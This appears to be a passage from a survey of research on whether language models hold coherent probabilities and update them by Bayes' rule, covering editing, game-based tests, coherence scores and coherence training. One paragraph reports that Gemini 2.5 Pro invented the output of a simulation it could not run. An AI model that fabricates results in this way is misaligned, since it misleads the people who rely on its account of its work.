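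Suppose 60 per cent of one university's former students are politicians, compared with 10 per cent of another's. If we know a woman studied at one of the two, and our credence that it was the first rises from 0.05 to 0.95, then by the law of total probability our credence that she is a politician should rise from 0.125 to 0.575. In one test, Hase and colleagues edited a model to change the university a woman had attended. The edit should also have changed her most probable occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", but the edited model gave the new university and kept the old occupation.

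The edited model always gave the new fact when asked for it directly, but when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, it answered correctly only 1 per cent of the time. It often didn't even accept a sentence saying that the new fact was true.

The failure isn't all due to editing, because the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation were as badly matched before the edits as after them. The model had memorised over 90 per cent of the facts in its corpus but had apparently never learned what "not", "and" and "or" mean. It had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues expected that a larger model might do better. More generally, they worried that learning to predict a fixed body of text gives a model no practice at revising its beliefs when the world changes. But they noted evidence that fine-tuned models sometimes rely more on sources that have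 proved informative, so some ability to weigh evidence may develop anyway.

Hofweber and colleagues wouldn't call the edited model's mistakes a failure to conditionalise, because they don't count an edit as evidence. Later models are much better at working out what follows from new information, but in the experiments that show this, the information was in the context and the weights stayed fixed.

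### Animals and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They tested whether models' probabilities are coherent, how close their updated probabilities are to the exact Bayesian ones, and whether mistaken updates lead to worse choices about what to investigate next.

The coherence test used 30 sets of questions about future events. Some sets paired an event with its negation, some worded the same event in two ways, and some asked about a series of thresholds. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.80 that Nvidia's share price would close below 150 dollars on some day in 2026, but 0.90 that it would close below 140, even though any close below 140 is also below 150. Errors like this appeared in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and question type. When the questions were asked within one conversation,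 errors fell to 10 per cent of sets for Gemini and a single set for Gemma 4 31B. The figures for separate conversations may exaggerate the problem, because even tiny mismatches counted as errors and the answers involved some random sampling.

The researchers used two games to test updating. In one of these, Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, it rates how well every animal on its list fits all the replies so far. The researchers also asked the model how likely each reply would be for each animal, and combined those likelihoods by Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with the model's ratings, so the test measures the model against its own judgments, much as the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient does.

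In the other game, ProteinWorld, a model has to classify an unknown protein by choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The proteins are fictional, so they can't have been in the model's training data. The model's context contains the prior, the results so far and the exact probability of every result for every protein. Together these determine a single correct posterior.

In one small example, four proteins have equal priors. A measurement of −1.47 is about 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two. The correct posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. With reasoning switched off, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. It favored the right protein and excluded the right two, but it gave odds of less than 2 to 1 when the evidence supported about 29 to 1. With reasoning on, it gave exactly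 the correct posterior.

The full experiments followed the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five models tested departed far from Bayes' rule after only a few pieces of evidence, and they chose worse experiments as a result. By the end of the games, a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points higher, on average, than any of these models did. Weaker models almost never identified the animal.

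Three of the five models had a reasoning mode, and turning it on improved all three. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were almost exactly right however many results they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B found the protein as well as the Bayesian program did. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or cases where the model ran out of tokens before finishing. The models were also very inefficient, rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens.

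A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the solver has to estimate them by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one example.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
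| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. It had no means of running one, so it made up the output. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave two live possibilities a probability of 0. This is an especially bad mistake for a Bayesian, because multiplying odds of 0 by any likelihood ratio leaves them at 0, and no later evidence can correct the error. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the right answer. (Gemma 4 31B, in the same position without code, didn't pretend to have run anything.)

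Filbry and colleagues conclude that researchers may no longer need to do the updating for their models. BED-LLM, an earlier system for Twenty Questions, takes only individual likelihoods from a model and combines them itself. Current reasoning models did about as well as BED-LLM when the researchers told them to carry out the whole procedure.

### Calculating a posterior and changing one's mind

The near-perfect results in ProteinWorld show that a reasoning model can solve a probability problem when it is given all the numbers, which isn't quite the same as revising its own credences. A student might get full marks on an exam on Bayes' rule and still barely adjust her opinion of a friend when she hears something new about him. Twenty Questions is better evidence of how models revise their own credences, because the model used its own likelihoods. Its agreement with Bayes' rule was good but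 less exact than in ProteinWorld.

Conditionalisation therefore describes the best reasoning models fairly well when the evidence is in one conversation, the hypotheses are clear, and the models can run code for hard calculations. It describes models that answer without reasoning much less well, because their credences often move in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The one careful test of edited weights found almost no sign of conditionalisation, though it used a very small model.

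A model that updates perfectly within every conversation can still reach different credences across conversations if its priors vary. Suppose it starts one conversation with a credence of 0.2 in Austen and another with 0.3. The same remark, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raises its credence to 0.43 in the first and 0.56 in the second. Both updates are correct, but no single believer with that evidence could hold both credences.

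## What a coherence score measures and what training for coherence changes

Credences of 0.43 and 0.56 that the man's favourite author is Austen conflict if they are based on the same evidence, and an evaluator can see this without knowing who his favourite author is. She can likewise score a model's forecasts of next year's elections for coherence today, but must wait for the results to score their accuracy or calibration.

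A coherence score can reveal some inaccuracy before the outcome is known. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) presents a theorem by Predd and others that replacing incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score by at least the squared distance between the two sets. When the forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain moves to 0.5 and 0.5, her score improves by 0.02, which is exactly the squared distance. With other sets of events, the improvement can be larger. So an evaluator who knows nothing about the weather can still say that at least 0.02 of her error was avoidable.

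### What the score leaves out

She can't say how much error remains. The forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150 per cent got a perfect coherence score. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, point out that a model can also pass by committing to neither a statement nor its negation. Such a model never contradicts itself, but it is no use for reasoning.

Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose that every evening a forecaster gives the probability that it will rain the next day, that it will stay dry, and that the sun will rise. Exactly two of these happen each day, so if she always gives each a probability of 2/3, she is perfectly calibrated. But her credences in rain and no rain sum to 4/3. If a bookmaker sold her a $1 bet on each at those probabilities, he would collect about $1.33 and pay out $1 whatever the weather.

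Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use a similar constant forecaster in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration is too weak a standard. They add that calibration depends on which questions the evaluator pools. On the sunrise questions alone, the forecaster is badly calibrated, because she gives sunrise a probability of 2/3 and the sun always rises.

Coherence scores also depend on which questions the evaluator asks. If the station had asked only about rain and sunrise, nobody could have faulted her answers. Some conflicts appear only when an evaluator considers several answers together. Suppose a model is certain that Ann and Bob voted differently on a yes-or-no motion, that Bob and Carol did, and that Ann and Carol did. Any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three, so an evaluator who checks the answers in pairs will miss the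 conflict. A computer can easily check all 14 of Andrews and Sarkar's stock events at once, but each new yes-or-no event can double the number of possible outcomes. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking a whole set of credences is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set.

### Lower confidence in easier questions

At a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Matta and colleagues presented CoherenceBench, a set of tests that checks whether a model's confidence obeys the probability axioms, stays stable under rewording and tracks the truth. They mainly studied Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking and measured its confidence in three ways: asking it to state the probability that its answer was right, reading the probability it gave to "true" when asked to verify the answer, and drawing 16 answers and counting how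 many agreed.

One test uses two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" The researchers compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, given the director's name. They reasoned that the second step can't be harder than the whole question, so the model shouldn't be less confident on it. When they measured confidence by repeated sampling, the model was less confident on the second step for 31 per cent of the questions.

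The rate was only 4.9 per cent when they used the model's own reports of its confidence, because those reports were nearly always close to 1. But when the model gave several rival answers to one factual question, its reported probabilities for them should have summed to 1, and the sum was off by about 5 on average. Repeated sampling gave the best-calibrated measure of confidence but also revealed the most violations on the two-step questions. Matta and colleagues also found that common ways of improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

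The figure of 31 per cent probably overstates the model's incoherence, because sixteen answers are a small sample. If a model would give its favourite answer 70 per cent of the time on the whole question and 80 per cent of the time on the second step, the two counts would come out in the wrong order about a fifth of the time by chance. Chance is less likely to explain large drops, and Matta and colleagues say that many were substantial.

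A coherent model can also have a good reason to be less confident about the second step. Suppose it is nearly sure that a film's director is a celebrity whose birthplace it knows, but the real director is obscure. If the researchers then supply the real director's name, the model should become less sure where the director was born. The test counts this as a violation, although the model has only responded to new evidence.

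### Repair from outside

A developer who wants coherent answers can correct the model's output without changing the model. A program collects the model's answers, finds the nearest coherent set and reports that instead. Hess and Levine prove that the nearest set is unique for a wide range of distance measures, but the set depends on the measure. For example, a model might give the same claim a credence of 0.9 in one conversation and 0.5 in another. The nearest single credence by squared distance is the average, 0.7. The measure that corresponds to log loss averages the log odds instead, so odds of 9 and 1 become 3, a credence of 0.75.

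Repair always improves the total Brier score, but it can make particular answers worse. Suppose a model gives a false claim 0.9 in one wording and 0.3 in another, and repair replaces both with 0.6. The total score falls from 0.90 to 0.72, but the answer that was correctly below one half is now above it. Dragonevskiy tried this kind of repair on a small Qwen model. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell by about 3 points on pairs that worded the same statement differently.

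After such a repair, the axioms describe the model and program together, but they describe the model itself no better than before, because the program corrects the model's output without changing the model. The size of the correction is still evidence about the model. Hess and Levine suggest taking readings of a model's internal activity from several probes. If the readings need little correction, we might say that the model has beliefs about the subject. If they need a lot, the model may have none, or the probes may have failed to find them.

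### Training against incoherence

Training can change the model itself. The artificial language in Betz and Richardson's 2023 experiment could express only the order of 200 objects, yet even models trained on consistent texts started with incoherent credences. They mention Condorcet's voting paradox as a possible cause. A model that follows the majority of its texts on each pair of objects can place A before B, B before C, and C before A, even though each text is consistent.

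Training on texts that the models had written themselves gradually made their credences coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence, the models adjusted their other credences roughly as conditionalisation requires, and they needed continued self-training to keep the whole set coherent. The result is more impressive because nobody had told the models which of their beliefs conflicted, but it may not carry over to ordinary text because the language was so simple.

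*Revealed Rationality* proposes a more direct method, which uses the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee as a penalty during training. A developer can calculate this penalty from the model's answers to invented questions, without outcomes or human raters. The paper suggests having a second model search for questions that expose conflicts, and asking each question in several wordings. It reports no training experiments, and it warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs.

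Dragonevskiy's experiments, which have not been peer reviewed, show why the warning matters. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit a bookmaker could guarantee from pairs of its answers. Some pairs were a statement and its negation, and others were the same statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Incoherence on negations almost disappeared, but half of the training runs failed because the model ended up either assigning 0.5 to everything or giving extreme credences that were coherent but had little to do with the truth.

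The next experiment added a Brier penalty on statements that Dragonevskiy knew to be true or false. The table shows the median guaranteed profit per unit staked for negations and the mean for formats.

| Training | Statement and negation | Two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and bookmaker's profit | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

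The full method did not reduce accuracy. The model answered 85 per cent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83 per cent after training on facts only. The Brier penalty alone made negations more coherent, unsurprisingly, because it directly taught the model that a negation is false when the statement is true. It did not improve coherence across the two formats.

Other results also suggest that training for accuracy improves coherence but doesn't make a model fully coherent. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Chandak and others in which a model trained on the outcomes of its forecasts became more coherent, although it wasn't trained for coherence. A later version of *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, reports that directly penalising guaranteed losses improved coherence more than fine-tuning on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike those used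 in training. A perfectly accurate model would have to be coherent, but an imperfect model can reduce its errors without making the remaining ones consistent with each other.

### Training on Bayesian examples

A developer can also train a model to copy a program that conditionalises. Qiu and others did this with the flight-booking task, using a method often called Bayesian teaching. *Revealed Rationality* reports that the gains from this training carried over to new tasks.

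In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the Bayesian-trained model with the one trained on users' actual choices, which had matched the Bayesian assistant less often. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its last choice. The researchers wanted to know whether the model also had Bayesian credences about the user and acted on them.

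Probes recovered something close to the assistant's credences from the middle layers of both models, though more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. The researchers then added to each model's internal activity a pattern typical of a user with, for example, a strong preference for cheap flights. They checked whether the model's recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77 per cent and the other model 52, where chance is 50. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect. So the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations depended on the credences the probes had found, which probing alone can't show.

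They also put each model's probed credences into the assistant's exact formula for choosing a flight. With the Bayesian-trained model's credences, the formula matched the assistant's choices 86 per cent of the time, barely better than the model's own 84 per cent. With the credences of the model trained on users' choices, it matched 78 per cent of the time, well above that model's own 69 per cent. That model's credences therefore contained information that its choices didn't reflect, whereas the Bayesian-trained model's remaining mistakes came mainly from its credences.

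This is better evidence for the descriptive claim than a high score would be, because it concerns how the model reaches its recommendations. But it comes from a single task with a short list of possible preferences. The training also passes on the assistant's prior, which isn't justified just because the model copies it.

### A disposition or a fit to the test

A model that has become coherent in general should give answers that fit together even on questions unlike any it trained on. Dragonevskiy's model partly met this standard. It trained only on pairs of statements, but in all ten runs it also became more coherent about chains such as "A is longer than B, B is longer than C". Coherence on conjunctions showed no clear change in the first experiment. In a model from another family, Phi-3.5, the guaranteed profit on negations was almost exactly zero for the trained wording and 0.005 for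 a wording that never appeared in training. That is a noticeable rise, but training on facts alone left the profit at 0.126. All these questions came from similar templates, so nobody knows whether the effect would hold in ordinary conversation.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had more modest success with a related aim. They trained models to keep the same beliefs in different contexts, which made the models' knowledge of less common facts about 30 per cent less brittle.

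A good score can be misleading even without special training. On Dragonevskiy's original test, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a median guaranteed profit of almost zero. But it gave nearly certain answers about almost everything, including claims about invented objects. A model that is always certain easily passes many coherence tests. When Dragonevskiy compared its answers in the two formats, 13 per cent of the statements allowed a guaranteed profit above 0.25. The conflicts were concentrated on subjects where the model seemed to be guessing, such as mountain heights and river lengths.

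Training on a coherence score also makes the score less informative about other qualities, such as accuracy. In Andrews and Sarkar's comparison, the more coherent models were usually more accurate. That may not hold for models trained on the score, since Dragonevskiy's failed runs became coherent by ceasing to track the truth.

Another check is whether a model's choices agree with the probabilities it states. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models in a prediction market often bet against their own confident predictions, and that better-calibrated models were sometimes less consistent in their actions. The bookmaker in Dragonevskiy's training is imaginary, and the model never chooses whether to accept a bet, so it could learn to give coherent answers and still bet as badly as before. Showing that its credences, in the sense of dispositions to act, have become coherent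 would require testing its choices too.

### Coherence in the controller

Many AI systems now combine several models and tools, with a controller that decides which to consult and when to stop. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue that the controller's decisions should be consistent with Bayesian reasoning but that the individual models needn't be Bayesian.

In one of their examples, a controller has to judge whether a piece of code will pass its tests. Suppose its credence that the code will pass is 0.6, and it consults a reviewing model that approves 90 per cent of good code and 30 per cent of bad code. If the reviewer approves, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which is a credence of about 0.82. The controller should pay for another review only if the expected benefit to its decision exceeds the cost.

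They give several reasons for not making the models themselves Bayesian. Keeping a probability distribution over all of a model's weights takes too much computation, and models often fail tests such as the martingale test. Token probabilities also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty, because they can be spread across several wordings of the same answer. These reasons are weaker for problems with a clear list of hypotheses, where Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models can update very accurately on their own. But a controller with one lasting set of credences would still help with conflicts between conversations.

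The controller needs good estimates of how reliable and how independent its models are. If a second reviewer also approves the code, and the controller treats the two opinions as independent, its credence rises to 0.93. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, its approval may add almost nothing. Papamarkou and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend smaller updates, checked against actual results. They also concede that there is little evidence that simpler systems built on prompts and fixed workflows need an explicit Bayesian controller to perform well.

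If engineers build such a controller correctly, the probability axioms will describe its credences because the engineers programmed it to follow them. Other systems pair a language model with a module that enforces consistency. Betz and Richardson had already noted that the success of these systems is no evidence either way about whether language models can become rational by learning to predict text.
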